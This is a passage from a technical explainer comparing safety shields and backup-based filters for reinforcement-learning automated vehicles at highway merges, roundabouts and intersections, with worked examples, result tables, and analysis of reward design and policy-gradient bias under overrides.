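where *d* is the gap to the car ahead, *v* is the follower's speed and τ is the time headway, the time the follower would take to cover the gap. Hegde and Bouroche set τ to 0.5 seconds. At 25 metres per second the car needs a gap of 12.5 metres, so a 20-metre gap gives it 7.5 metres of spare distance, and a 10-metre gap leaves it 2.5 metres short.

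If the shield only required *h* to be nonnegative, a car could rush up to the limit and then be unable to brake in time. The shield therefore limits how much of the spare distance may disappear in one step:

$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\eta)\,h_t$$

With η at 1, the car could use up all its spare distance in one step. Hegde and Bouroche tried different values and settled on 0.0325, so a car may lose at most 3.25% of its remaining spare distance per step. The shield runs 15 times a second, so the car can lose at most about 39% in a second. The car can keep approaching the limit, but more and more slowly, and it never crosses it if every step satisfies the condition.

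Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second, 13.6 metres behind a car that holds a steady 24.6. As in the earlier examples, cars speed up and slow down by at most 3 metres per second squared. The policy has chosen to speed up, so the low-level controller asks for 25.2 metres per second at the next step. The shield then makes this calculation:

1. The car needs a gap of 12.5 metres, plus a buffer of about 0.1 metres because the gap it needs will grow as it speeds up. That leaves 1 metre to spare.
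2. The spare distance may shrink by 3.25 centimetres in the next fifteenth of a second, so the car may close in at 0.49 metres per second.
3. The highest speed that satisfies the condition is 24.6 + 0.49, or 25.09 metres per second.

The shield lowers the speed command by 0.11 metres per second. The car still speeds up, but at 1.3 metres per second squared instead of 3.

The priority supervisor could only accept "speed up" or replace it with a different manoeuvre. A choice between manoeuvres cannot be adjusted slightly, so Hegde and Bouroche leave the policy's choice alone and correct the speed command that the controller derives from it. They correct speed rather than acceleration because, in their model, an acceleration command does not change the car's position until the step after next, and the barrier condition covers only the next step.

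Defining safety by time headway also reduces the data a car needs about the one ahead. *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) analyses controllers that use data from the car ahead to follow it. The following car can keep a safe time headway without responding to the leader's acceleration, but must respond to it to keep a safe distance or a safe time to conflict.

### The Hybrid Safety Shield assumes the worst

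The spare distance at the next step also depends on what the car ahead does. The Hybrid Safety Shield, which Hegde and Bouroche published in 2025, assumes the worst case, that the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. In the example, the car ahead would slow from 24.6 to 24.4 metres per second, and the follower could go no faster than 24.89. The follower would have to brake at 1.7 metres per second squared, even though the car ahead intends to hold its speed.

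In return, each car can protect itself without a central station, a checking order or any knowledge of the other cars' plans. The shield finds the smallest sufficient correction by solving a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly:

$$\min \; \lVert \Delta v \rVert + K\varepsilon$$

Here Δ*v* is the correction, and the slack variable ε is the amount by which the solution may break the barrier condition. The constant *K* is large so that the program breaks the condition only as a last resort. The program also respects the car's limits on braking and acceleration, so without ε it would have no solution when the car cannot brake hard enough. The slack variable lets the program choose the speed that breaks the condition least, but the car loses its safety guarantee, a weakness that Xu and colleagues find in one-step barrier conditions generally.

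The shield is a hybrid because it controls steering with a rule instead of an optimisation. A car may start changing lanes only if its gaps to the nearest cars ahead and behind in the target lane both satisfy the barrier condition. The required rear gap depends on the speed of the car behind, since that car would have to brake. If the condition fails halfway through the lane change, the car steers back to the centre of its old lane.

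An implementation of this rule should also require both gaps to be long enough at the start. When a gap is too short, *h* is negative, but the published inequality still accepts the lane change if the gap is growing fast enough. For example, a car 7.5 metres short of the gap it needs would pass the check if the gap were growing at about 3.7 metres per second.

While a car keeps its lane, its shield accounts only for the car ahead, as the priority supervisor's substitution rule does. Ignoring the car behind is less dangerous with barrier-function shields because that car has its own shield, which allows for hard braking by the car in front.

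Hegde and Bouroche tested the hybrid shield at a simulated ramp with two to six automated vehicles in light traffic and four to eight in moderate traffic, with no human-driven cars. Over 100 test episodes, the shielded vehicles had no crashes, while the unshielded baseline averaged 6.3 in light traffic and 5 in moderate traffic. With the shield, average speed rose from 27.70 to 28.36 metres per second in light traffic and fell from 27.32 to 26.54 in moderate traffic.

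The headway record is stronger evidence of safety than the crash count. Every 200 training episodes were followed by 20 test episodes, in which the shortest headway of any car at any step was recorded. In moderate traffic, it never fell below 0.5 seconds. Three training runs of 20,000 episodes each gave 6,000 test episodes. If these were all different, the true rate of violations is probably below 0.05% per episode.

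The experiments left out traffic with more than eight vehicles because it might not offer enough chances for a safe lane change. When all the cars are travelling at 25 metres per second, a 5-metre car merging between two others needs 12.5 metres in front and 12.5 behind, so the gap must be 30 metres, or slightly more with the buffers. Cars that follow one another at the shortest allowed headway leave only 12.5 metres between them. The worst-case assumption makes merging harder still, because the merging car has to allow for the car ahead braking and the car behind speeding up at the same moment.

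The 2025 shield requires the full lengthwise gap to the car ahead in the next lane. The 2024 design had a more flexible condition, which the design paper did not test. Hegde and Bouroche expressed the sideways and lengthwise gaps as fractions of the distances needed and required the fractions to add up to at least 1. A car that had used up half of the sideways distance would need only half of the lengthwise distance, so it could move over gradually while the lengthwise gap opened.

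### MASS uses the commands that neighbours share

Automated vehicles that can communicate don't have to plan for one another's worst-case behaviour. In Hegde and Bouroche's Multi-Agent Safety Shield (MASS), published in February 2026, each car calculates its own safe speed and sends it to the cars that need it. In the example, the leader would report that it will hold 24.6 metres per second. The follower could then accelerate at 1.3 metres per second squared, whereas the hybrid shield would make it brake at 1.7.

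This sharing requires an order, because a car cannot finish its calculation until it has received the commands it depends on. The 2024 design had all cars decide one after another, from the front of the road to the back. MASS replaces this single queue with an interaction graph, which lists the cars that each car has to wait for:

- A car that keeps its lane waits for the car directly ahead.
- If a car from the next lane is moving into the space between those two, the car waits for the one moving in instead.
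- A car that changes lanes waits for the car ahead in its own lane and the car ahead in the target lane.

Under the shield's rule, a car changing lanes has precedence over the car behind it in the new lane. The shield lets the lane change start only if the gap is long enough, so the car behind has room to let the merging car finish. The car behind treats the merging car as its new leader and slows down if necessary to keep its half-second headway. If it could speed up and close the gap, the merging car would have to steer back into its old lane.

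No car waits for a car behind it, so the cars cannot wait for one another in a circle. A circle could form if a merging car had to wait for the car behind it in the target lane, because that car is already waiting for the merging one. Hegde and Bouroche therefore leave the rear car out of the merging car's list. The lane-change rule still considers the rear car, but uses the worst-case assumption.

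The graph is a partial order, so it sets which car decides first only where one car's decision affects another's. Two cars in different lanes can decide at the same time if neither is changing lanes. The order follows from the cars' positions and intended manoeuvres, so there is no priority score and no weights to tune.

The order MASS uses should also give better forecasts than the 2021 order. In the 2021 order, a short gap raises a car's priority score, so the supervisor often checks a follower before the car in front of it and has to predict what the front car will do next. MASS always sets the front car's command first, so it already has that car's command for the next step when it checks the follower.

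The earlier example, in which approving a ramp car's merge left the through-lane car with no safe action, would turn out differently if all three cars were automated and ran MASS. Because the ramp car would merge behind the through-lane car, it would have to wait for that car's decision, which is the order that worked in the example. MASS would also reject the merge outright, because the ramp car is only 4 metres behind and the minimum gap is 12.5 metres.

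The disadvantage is that long queues of cars create long chains of decisions. With 11 cars in single file, the last one waits for the other ten to decide. If all 11 must decide within one 67-millisecond step, each has about 6 milliseconds to receive a command, solve its optimisation problem and send the result. The published results cover headway, speed and merging, but not computing time.

### A reward for efficiency only

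Hegde and Bouroche also changed the policy's reward. The original reward penalises collisions and any headway below 1.2 seconds. When a shield keeps cars half a second apart, the collision penalty rarely applies, and the headway penalty encourages cars to leave more than twice the gap that the shield requires. This wastes road space in dense traffic.

The new reward for MASS drops the collision penalty and reverses the headway term, so a car earns more by following closely:

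$$r = -\log\frac{d}{\tau v} + 4\,r_{\text{speed}} + 8\,r_{\text{merge}}$$

The speed and merging terms are unchanged from the original. The speed term has a maximum of 1, and the merging term is a penalty of up to 1. A car travelling at 25 metres per second gains 0.69 points per step if it halves its gap from 25 to 12.5 metres, about the same as it would gain by driving 3.5 metres per second faster. A car waiting at the very end of the merge lane loses 8 points per step, twice the most it can gain from speed.

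This reward makes the policy depend on the shield. It encourages following as closely as possible and does not directly discourage crashes, so the policy would probably drive dangerously if the shield failed.

### The comparison in dense traffic

Hegde and Bouroche trained each system five times with different random seeds and tested the best policies over 100 episodes. The traffic consisted of 7 to 11 vehicles, all automated. The last column is the share of ramp cars that merged onto the highway, and the numbers after ± are standard errors across the five training runs.

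| System | Reward | Minimum headway (s) | Speed (m/s) | Ramp cars merged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | Original | 0.00 | 26.26 ± 1.52 | 76.91 ± 14.96 |
| Priority supervisor | Original | 0.00 | 25.83 ± 0.84 | 89.08 ± 2.42 |
| Hybrid shield | Original | 0.72 ± 0.03 | 21.95 ± 0.31 | 52.75 ± 7.07 |
| Hybrid shield | Efficiency only | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 23.87 ± 0.09 | 69.95 ± 1.08 |
| MASS | Original | 0.59 ± 0.03 | 23.23 ± 0.40 | 69.26 ± 3.65 |
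| MASS | Efficiency only | 0.59 ± 0.01 | 24.71 ± 0.09 | 83.36 ± 0.38 |

Both shields kept every car at least half a second behind the one ahead, including in the test episodes run during training, of which MASS had about 10,000. This is good evidence that the shields work as designed when every car cooperates and the simulator matches the shield's model of the vehicles.

The priority supervisor's minimum headway of zero means that it allowed at least one crash, but fifty crashes would give the same figure. The unshielded policy's minimum headway is also zero, so the table doesn't show whether the supervisor prevented most of that policy's crashes or hardly any. A crash count would have shown this, and Hegde and Bouroche did publish one for the hybrid shield in 2025.

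The crash does not contradict the zero collisions in the original study, because about 90 test episodes were too few to rule out occasional collisions. If the supervisor failed to prevent a crash in 1% of episodes, it would still have about a 40% chance of completing 90 episodes without one, and about a 63% chance of at least one crash in 100 episodes.

The mix of vehicles also differed. Chen and colleagues' densest traffic had the same 7 to 11 vehicles, but only 4 to 6 of them were automated. In the later test all of them were, so there were nearly twice as many automated vehicles and no simulated human drivers. This may have made the supervisor's job harder, because its forecasts can be much further off for automated vehicles than for simulated human drivers.

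The supervisor was also correcting a policy trained with a different algorithm. Chen and colleagues used their own, while Hegde and Bouroche used MAPPO, which had crashed more often in the original dense-traffic tests. Hegde and Bouroche also do not report how far ahead the supervisor looked, and a short look-ahead had made the original supervisor almost useless in dense traffic.

The supervisor also merged the most cars. In the fairest comparison, between systems trained with the original reward, it merged 89% of ramp cars, while MASS merged 69% and the hybrid shield 53%. Some of this advantage must come from accepting gaps that the shields would refuse. A car that merges 8 metres behind another at 25 metres per second violates the half-second rule but does not necessarily crash. Without a crash count, we cannot tell how many of the extra merges were dangerous.

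With the efficiency-only reward, MASS came within six percentage points of the supervisor. That difference is a little over twice its standard error, which is suggestive but not conclusive with only five training runs per system. The difference in speed, about 1.1 metres per second, could easily be due to chance, as could the supervisor's lead over the unshielded policy, whose merging rate varied greatly between training runs.

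On these figures, MASS looks like the better choice for a ramp where every car is automated. It prevented every crash in the test and gives up little or no efficiency. The efficiency-only reward would not be a sensible way to improve the priority supervisor, which still allows crashes and so needs a policy that tries to avoid them.

The shields can keep ramp cars from merging, a drawback that minimum headway does not measure. About one ramp car in six failed to merge under MASS, and nearly half failed under the hybrid shield with the original reward. Some of these cars might have merged later, since an episode lasts only 20 seconds, but on a real road, stopping at the end of the merge lane would itself be dangerous.

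### How much of the gain comes from the shield

MASS with its new reward merged 31 percentage points more ramp cars than the hybrid shield with the original one. The two intermediate versions show that only about half of this gain comes from the shield:

| | Original reward | Efficiency-only reward | Gain from the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid shield | 52.75% | 69.95% | 17.20 points |
| MASS | 69.26% | 83.36% | 14.10 points |
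| Gain from the shield | 16.51 points | 13.41 points | |

Hegde and Bouroche call the 17-point gain from the reward (52.75% to 69.95%) "small" and the 13-point gain from the shield (69.95% to 83.36%) "significant", perhaps because the shield's gain was measured more precisely. Its standard error is only about 1 point. The reward's gain has a standard error of about 7 points because the hybrid shield's results with the original reward varied a lot between training runs. Both gains are probably real, and the data do not support treating the reward as a minor detail.

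The new reward increased speed more than the change of shield did. It added 1.9 metres per second with the hybrid shield and 1.5 with MASS, while switching from the hybrid shield to MASS added 1.3 with the original reward and 0.8 with the new one. The new reward also made training much more consistent. With MASS, it reduced the standard error of the merging rate from 3.65 points to 0.38.

The hybrid shield has a clearer effect than MASS on how closely cars follow one another. The minimum headway was 0.59 seconds under MASS with either reward, and 0.64 seconds under the hybrid shield even when the reward favored following closely. This fits the difference in design, because a car under the shield has to allow for sudden braking at every step and so stays further back than a car under MASS, which has access to its leader's next command.

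## A 2026 filter that keeps a stopping plan for every vehicle

In 2026, Xu and colleagues published Backup-Horizon CBF, a filter for roads where every vehicle is automated. It ensures that a car that is safe now will still have a safe action later. The barrier-function shields and the priority supervisor don't ensure this, because the shields check only the next step and the supervisor checks only the next second or two. Backup-Horizon CBF has no priority order. At every step, it accepts an action only if it predicts that all the vehicles could still brake to a standstill afterwards without a collision.

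### How far ahead a check has to look

The priority supervisor looks ahead eight steps of 0.2 seconds, or 1.6 seconds in total. At a constant 25 metres per second, a car covers 40 metres in that time, but braking to a stop at 6 metres per second squared would take about 4.2 seconds and 52 metres. The supervisor could therefore approve "idle" with a stationary vehicle 45 metres ahead, when the car is already too close to stop. Chen and colleagues chose the length of the look-ahead by testing, not from the stopping time.

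The short look-ahead is not always too short, because a car that follows another rarely needs its full stopping distance. The car ahead also takes time to stop. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives a formula for the gap a follower needs. If both cars can brake equally hard and the follower does not speed up while it reacts, the formula reduces to

$$d_{\min} = v_r\,\rho + \frac{v_r^2 - v_f^2}{2a}$$

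where *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time and *a* is the braking rate. (If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.) With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, a car that follows another at the same 25 metres per second needs only 5 metres. If the front car is travelling at 22 metres per second, the follower needs about 17.

Often the follower only has to match the front car's speed. If the front car holds 22 metres per second, a follower that brakes at 6 metres per second squared matches it in half a second, and the gap shrinks by less than a metre. Traffic in the merging tests mostly kept moving, which may be why eight steps did so well there.

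The problem arises when the front car stops. Suppose the follower is 10 metres behind and both cars start braking at the same moment. The gap shrinks by 3 metres every second, so 5.2 metres remain when the eight-step forecast ends. The cars collide 1.7 seconds later, so even a perfect forecast of that length would miss the collision.

Looking more than nine steps ahead did not help the supervisor, probably because its predictions of other vehicles became less accurate. The Backup-Horizon CBF can look further ahead because it predicts a braking manoeuvre that each of the other vehicles keeps available by agreement, instead of guessing what those vehicles will do.

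### Always keeping a backup

The supervisor lacks what control engineers call recursive feasibility, which means that if a safe action exists now, one will also exist at every later step. One-step barrier conditions lack it too. Suppose a car approaches a stationary vehicle at 50 kilometres per hour, and the barrier lets the distance shrink by at most 20% per tenth of a second. The car covers 1.4 metres in that time, so the condition doesn't require braking until the distance is down to 7 metres, even though the car needs 16 metres to stop. Lowering the limit to 4% would fix this case, but the car would have to start slowing down from about 35 metres away.

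A backup manoeuvre avoids the problem. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) proposed simulating one step of the learned policy followed by a fixed fallback, which for a car could be braking hard. If the fallback brings the simulated system safely to rest, the learned action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback takes over for that step, and it is certain to work because the previous check already covered it. The policy regains control as soon as one of its actions passes.

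With several robots, the simplest version makes all of them brake whenever one is in danger. *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019) makes only the endangered robots brake, then checks again, since a braking robot may get in the way of another. In the paper's example, the middle of three robots must brake for an obstacle. The robot on its right would then run into it, so the right-hand robot brakes too, while the third carries on.

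Judging an action by its fallback can also block safe actions. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car in a clear lane of a five-lane highway. The fallback was a change to another lane, with a moving vehicle in between. Model predictive shielding let the car follow its normal controller only 67.5% of the time because an immediate lane change would often have been unsafe. A method called gatekeeper, which also considers switching to the fallback later, did not override the controller in any of the five trials.

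### The stopping plan and its smallest margin

In Xu and colleagues' filter, each vehicle's backup manoeuvre is to brake fully to a standstill while steering along the centre of its planned route. A vehicle can always do this within its braking and steering limits. The manoeuvre depends only on the vehicle's own state and route, so any other car that receives this information can calculate exactly how that vehicle would stop.

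The number of steps to predict depends on the speed. With steps of 0.1 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared, 26 steps are enough at 50 kilometres per hour, and 44 at 25 metres per second. By then every vehicle has stopped, so nothing further can change. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) explains that the main challenge with backup methods is finding a fallback together with a set of final states in which it keeps the system safe. This filter avoids that difficulty because its final states are those in which all the vehicles are stationary and clear of one another.

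The filter treats each vehicle as a rectangle and measures its distance from the lane boundaries and the other vehicles. The required clearances are small: 2 centimetres from a boundary and 10 from another vehicle. The safety margin *h* is the distance left after subtracting the clearance. The backup value *B* is the smallest margin over the whole stopping manoeuvre:

$$B(x_k) = \min_{1 \le t \le N} h(\bar{x}_{k+t})$$

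Here *x_k* is the state of all the vehicles at step *k*, *x̄* is the predicted state if they all brake from now on, and *N* is the number of steps until they have all stopped.

For example, two cars are travelling in single file, 8 metres apart, with the follower at 12 metres per second and the leader at 9. In the filter's step-by-step model, if both brake now, the follower covers 12.6 metres and the leader 7.2, so they stop 2.6 metres apart. Subtracting the 10-centimetre clearance gives a backup value of 2.5 metres.

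The filter then limits how fast this value may fall:

$$B(x_{k+1}) \ge (1-\lambda)\,B(x_k)$$

This is a barrier condition like the ones in the headway shields, but it applies to the room left after an emergency stop instead of the present gap. Xu and colleagues set λ to 0.5 in their main tests, so the two cars may use up 1.25 metres of their backup value in the next step. With λ at 1, they could use up all of it, and the filter would accept exactly the same actions as model predictive shielding. Shielding would still replace a rejected action with full braking, while the filter would search for the closest acceptable one.

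### Dividing the permitted decrease between two cars

The 1.25 metres belong to the pair, but each car has to choose its own action without knowing what the other is about to do. The filter therefore gives each car a share in advance. Car *i*'s share is

$$\rho_i = \frac{f_i + \ell}{f_i + f_j + 2\ell}$$

where *f_i* is how far ahead of car *i* the other car lies (zero if it is behind), *f_j* is the same distance from car *j*'s point of view, and ℓ is a car length of 4.6 metres. The shares add up to 1. In the example, the follower gets 79%, or 0.99 metres, because it is the one closing the gap.

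If the follower held its speed for one step before braking, it would stop 1.2 metres further on than if it braked at once. This exceeds its share, so it has to decelerate at 1.1 metres per second squared or more. That minimum is far gentler than the 6 metres per second squared of a full emergency stop.

Dividing the decrease in advance can be wasteful. If the leader holds its speed, a filter that chose both cars' actions together would let the follower accelerate at the full 3 metres per second squared in this step. The decentralized filter can't allow this, because the follower has no information about whether the leader will use its share.

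Xu and colleagues also fix one direction for each pair of cars at each predicted step, along the line that separates the two braking cars. Their method measures both cars' departures from their predicted braking paths along this direction, so the two cars' shares of the permitted decrease in distance add up as intended. An earlier method checked each car against the other's predicted braking path and gave each half of the permitted decrease. This can fail when both cars depart from those paths at once, because their combined effect on the distance is not just the sum of the two separate effects.

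During each tenth of a second, every car does the following:

1. It broadcasts its state and route.
2. It calculates its own stopping manoeuvre and those of all the cars it could reach before both have stopped.
3. It works out its share of the permitted decrease for each of those cars.
4. It solves a quadratic program for the acceleration and steering closest to what the policy proposed.
5. It tests the result against the exact conditions, since the quadratic program uses a simplified version of them. If the result fails, the car adds the violated conditions and tries again, up to three times.
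6. If no attempt passes, it brakes fully along its route.

The exact check matters because a solver can return an action that is slightly wrong, or none at all. The simplified program may relax its conditions, as the one in the Hybrid Safety Shield does, but the exact check cannot.

*A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design for teams of robots that brake and turn differently. The filter blends each robot's proposed action with its backup and uses as much of the proposal as the stopping check allows. All the robots in a connected group use the same proportion, so one tight encounter can slow down robots elsewhere in the group.

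### Why a safe action always remains

The safety theorem applies to a starting state in which all the margins are nonnegative and would stay nonnegative if every vehicle braked. If every vehicle then takes only actions that pass the check, no vehicle will hit another or cross a lane boundary at any later step, and each vehicle will always have at least one action that passes.

The proof is by induction:

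- Full braking always passes the check in such a state, because it merely continues the manoeuvre that the filter has already predicted. The smallest margin along the rest of that manoeuvre cannot be lower than the smallest margin along all of it.
- Any other action that passes leaves a backup value of at least (1 − λ) times the old one, which cannot be negative. The vehicles' next positions are also safe, because an action affects a car's speed first and its position only one step later. Those positions were already part of the previous stopping manoeuvre.
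- The next state therefore meets the same requirements as the first, and the argument repeats.

The priority supervisor has no equivalent safeguard. In the earlier example, it approved a ramp car's merge that left the through-lane car with no safe action. Under this filter, one car's choice can't leave another without a safe action, because all the cars can still safely brake fully at the same time.

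The theorem has two practical gaps. It covers the moments when the filter runs, a tenth of a second apart, but not the motion between them. It also does not ensure that vehicles make progress, since a road full of stationary cars would satisfy it.

### Results at a roundabout and an intersection

Xu and colleagues tested the filter on real road layouts from Aachen, Germany, with 16 simulated vehicles at a roundabout and 12 at an intersection without traffic lights. To make the test hard, they used ten policies from early in training that drove fast and crashed often. Each policy drove three one-minute runs on each map, including the one it had not trained on. Collisions include contact with lane boundaries, and a crash between two vehicles counts twice. The fallback column shows how often a vehicle had to switch to full braking along its route.

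| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Fallbacks per 1,000 vehicle-steps | Vehicles reaching their exit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.87 |
| One-step barrier, exact vehicle shapes | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – | 0.91 |
| Best one-step barrier | 0.25 | 60 of 60 | – | 1.12 |
| Earlier backup barrier, fixed look-ahead | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.19 |
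| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 | 1.18 |
| Backup-Horizon CBF, centralized | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 | 1.21 |
| Backup-Horizon CBF, decentralized | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 | 1.20 |

The five one-step filters had between 0.25 and 1.22 collisions per kilometre, while every filter that kept a backup had none. The second row gives the most informative comparison, because that version differs from the full method only in looking one step ahead. A version that looked ahead to a standstill but used a simpler outline for each car also had no collisions. The longer look-ahead therefore prevented the collisions, not the exact geometry.

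Every collision under the one-step filters followed a step at which the barrier condition had no solution. The headway shields also look one step ahead, but they have a good record on highways, where all the cars move in the same direction at similar speeds. Those cars rarely need to stop for one another, while cars at a roundabout or crossing often do.

The 60 runs total about 14 hours of driving, while each of the original merging results came from at most half an hour. The runs also test something different, because the theorem already rules out collisions in a simulator that matches its assumptions. The absence of collisions therefore mainly confirms that the program works as designed.

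A vehicle goes through 1,000 steps in 100 seconds, so each vehicle braked fully about once every 1.5 seconds under model predictive shielding, compared with once every 30 seconds under the new filter. This greatly affects the ride but barely affects traffic flow, since vehicles reached their exits at almost the same rate under both.

The fixed-look-ahead method braked just as rarely and also had no collisions, but it lost its guarantee in almost a quarter of the runs. In these tests, the new filter's advantage over it was the guarantee.

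Xu and colleagues cite the priority supervisor but do not include it in the comparison. A fair test would need some adaptation, because this filter would have to correct the low-level controller's commands instead of the 2021 policy's choice of manoeuvre.

### One computer or one per car

The centralized version solves a single problem for all the vehicles. It took 80.6 milliseconds per step in the tests above, compared with 12.6 for the decentralized version. The decentralized figure is an estimate that assumes each car has its own computer.

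In a separate test at the roundabout, Xu and colleagues increased the number of vehicles from 2 to 50. With 20 or more vehicles, the centralized filter took longer than the 100 milliseconds available. The decentralized filter's average time rose only from 3.3 to 8.0 milliseconds, and 95% of its steps took less than 14 milliseconds. Each car considers only the vehicles it could reach before both have stopped, and this range shrinks in dense traffic because everyone drives more slowly. With 50 vehicles, no car had to consider more than 12 others.

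Average speeds under the centralized and decentralized filters differed by at most 1% with up to 20 vehicles and 5% with more, so the centralized filter gained almost nothing from being able, in principle, to find better combinations of actions. It also fell back on full braking more often, because it makes both cars in a pair brake when their check fails, while a decentralized filter brakes only its own car.

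Computing times would probably be longer on a highway, because cars have to account for each other at greater distances and the stopping manoeuvre has more steps. By the filter's formula, this distance is about 47 metres for two cars at 50 kilometres per hour and about 127 metres at 90 kilometres per hour. The 12.6-millisecond computing time leaves plenty of room for an increase, but the published tests do not include highway speeds.

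### Compared with recorded drivers

For a more realistic test, Xu and colleagues used drone recordings of the same roundabout, choosing periods with only cars and vans. The recordings contain 1,264 vehicles that drove 115 kilometres in total. A simulated automated vehicle replaced each of them, entering at the same time and speed and following the same route. The policies had received further training with the filter on.

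There were no collisions, and the median travel time fell 14%, from 12.0 to 10.3 seconds. Only 2.0% of the automated vehicles stopped before entering the roundabout, compared with 13.8% of the human drivers. But the ride was much rougher. Median jerk was 3.66 metres per second cubed, about four times the human figure of 0.94, because neither the filter nor the training reward discourages jerk.

About 90% of the time saved came before vehicles joined the ring. The automated vehicles were more likely than not to pull out ahead of a circulating car if it was at least 1.39 seconds away, while for human drivers the threshold was 3.89 seconds. In one case, the circulating car had to brake from 8.8 to about 3 metres per second to make room. The filter has no rule for right of way, so it allows any entry that leaves every vehicle able to stop.

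The automated vehicles had access to one another's routes and could cut in front of traffic that human drivers must give way to, so the 14% does not measure better driving under the same rules. Some of the gain would disappear if the automated vehicles had to follow the rules for human drivers.

The safety record covers only 4.4 vehicle-hours of recorded driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* puts human drivers' fatal accident rate in the United States at about one per million hours, so a test of this size can't show whether the system would be safer than people. The case for its safety therefore rests on the theorem, which applies only if its assumptions hold.

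### Why the guarantee does not cover mixed traffic

The theorem assumes that every vehicle is automated, runs the filter and shares its state and route without delay or lost messages. It also assumes that vehicles move exactly as the model predicts. The priority supervisor was designed for roads shared with human drivers, where the assumption that every vehicle is automated does not hold.

The guarantee does not cover a pair in which a human drives one of the cars, because it depends on both cars staying within their shares of the permitted decrease. A human who speeds up to close a gap may use more than both shares combined. The simulation with recorded traffic did not test this case because it replaced every human driver.

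A single automated car can keep a backup plan among human drivers if it allows for more than one way they might move. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model proposes the car's manoeuvres. The system predicts all the movements that its assumed traffic rules permit other road users, and keeps a fail-safe plan that works whichever of these movements they make. The plan is guaranteed to work only while people obey those rules, and allowing for more possible movements leaves the car less room to drive in.

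Merging adds another difficulty because a car that brakes fully halfway through a merge may stop across two lanes. This meets the filter's definition of safety if every approaching vehicle has reserved enough room to stop, but a human driver coming up behind will not have made such a reservation.

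## How overriding the policy changes what it learns

The Backup-Horizon CBF's guarantee holds for any policy, but only while the filter is running. Whether the policy itself becomes safer depends on its training. Several of these systems also run their safety check during training, so the vehicle sometimes takes a different action from the one the policy chose. The learning algorithm can then assign credit for the result to either action.

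### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the policy proposes "speed up", the supervisor substitutes "slow down", and the vehicle earns a reward of 1. If the program stores "speed up" with that reward, the policy learns what happens when it proposes speeding up under supervision. If the program stores "slow down" instead, the policy learns what slowing down leads to, but from a case in which it did not choose that action.

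Chen and colleagues store the substitute action, as do Liu and colleagues in their single-car version. Xu and colleagues store the action the policy proposed and subtract a penalty from the reward when the filter changes it.

Storing the substitute action suits Liu and colleagues' algorithm better than Chen and colleagues' because Liu and colleagues' is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy did not choose. It keeps up to 500,000 past steps in a buffer and uses them to estimate the value of each action in each state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training such estimates on the executed action, because otherwise the results would be attributed to actions the vehicle never took.

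The method still has a gap because it improves its policy by comparing the estimated values of all the actions, including those the supervisor vetoes. If the supervisor always vetoes "speed up" close behind another car, the buffer contains no example of speeding up there, and the network has to extrapolate from states with more room. It may overestimate the action's value, and no later experience will correct the mistake while the supervisor stays on.

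Chen and colleagues use an on-policy method, which assumes that the current policy chose every action it learns from. That assumption is false after the supervisor vetoes an action.

### Why the update becomes biased

An on-policy update raises or lowers the score that the network gives each action before it turns the scores into probabilities. On average, the update follows

$$g = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log \pi(a)\, A\right]$$

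where π(*a*) is the probability that the policy proposes action *a*, and *A* is the advantage. The formula gives the true slope of the expected reward only if *a* is the action that the policy drew.

Let *q*(*b*) be the probability that the vehicle executes action *b* after the supervisor's check, and let φ(*b*) be the action it executes when the policy proposes *b*. If the value function is accurate, the average update to the score of action *b* is

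$$g_b = \pi(b)\,A(\varphi(b)) \quad \text{with stored proposals}$$

$$g_b = q(b)\,A(b) \quad \text{with stored substitutes}$$

If the supervisor always vetoes an action, *q*(*b*) is zero, so the second rule never changes that action's score. The policy therefore gets no direct feedback about the vetoed proposals.

For example, take a state in which the supervisor always changes "speed up" to "slow down", and idling earns one point more than slowing down:

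| Action | Probability of proposal | Probability of execution | Advantage of what the vehicle does | Update, proposals stored | Update, substitutes stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 0.8 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.08 | 0 |
| Idle | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Slow down | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.01 | −0.09 |

Most of the unnecessary braking comes from proposals to speed up. If the proposals are stored, the policy becomes less likely to propose speeding up. If the substitutes are stored instead, this update penalizes only "slow down" and leaves the probability of "speed up" unchanged. Later updates would reduce that probability indirectly as idling becomes more likely, so the policy may still improve, but more slowly.

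An inaccurate value function makes the bias worse. Suppose the policy has two options, "speed up" with probability 0.9 and "slow down" with probability 0.1, and the supervisor again changes every "speed up" to "slow down". If the value function is one point too optimistic about this state, every stored action is "slow down" with an advantage of −1. The average update to the score for "slow down" is −0.9, which pushes the policy towards the action that the supervisor vetoes. If the program stores the policy's proposals instead, the same error cancels out on average.

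The size of the bias depends on how often the supervisor overrides the policy. If it vetoes one proposal in a hundred, the executed actions hardly differ from the proposed ones. Chen and colleagues report collision rates, speeds and computing times but not the share of vetoed actions, so it is hard to tell how much the bias affected their policy.

Action masking avoids the problem because it acts before the policy chooses.

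### A good substitute can hide a bad proposal

Storing the proposal removes the bias but doesn't necessarily teach the policy to drive safely. In the two-option example, the car slows down no matter which action the policy proposes, so both proposals earn the same return. Once the value function is accurate, the average update is zero, so training doesn't steer the policy away from proposing "speed up" nine times out of ten.

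Chen and colleagues' training objective includes a small bonus, with a weight of 0.01, for keeping the action probabilities spread out. In this example, the bonus would raise the score of "slow down" by about 0.002 per unit of learning rate, and would stop raising it once the two actions were equally likely.

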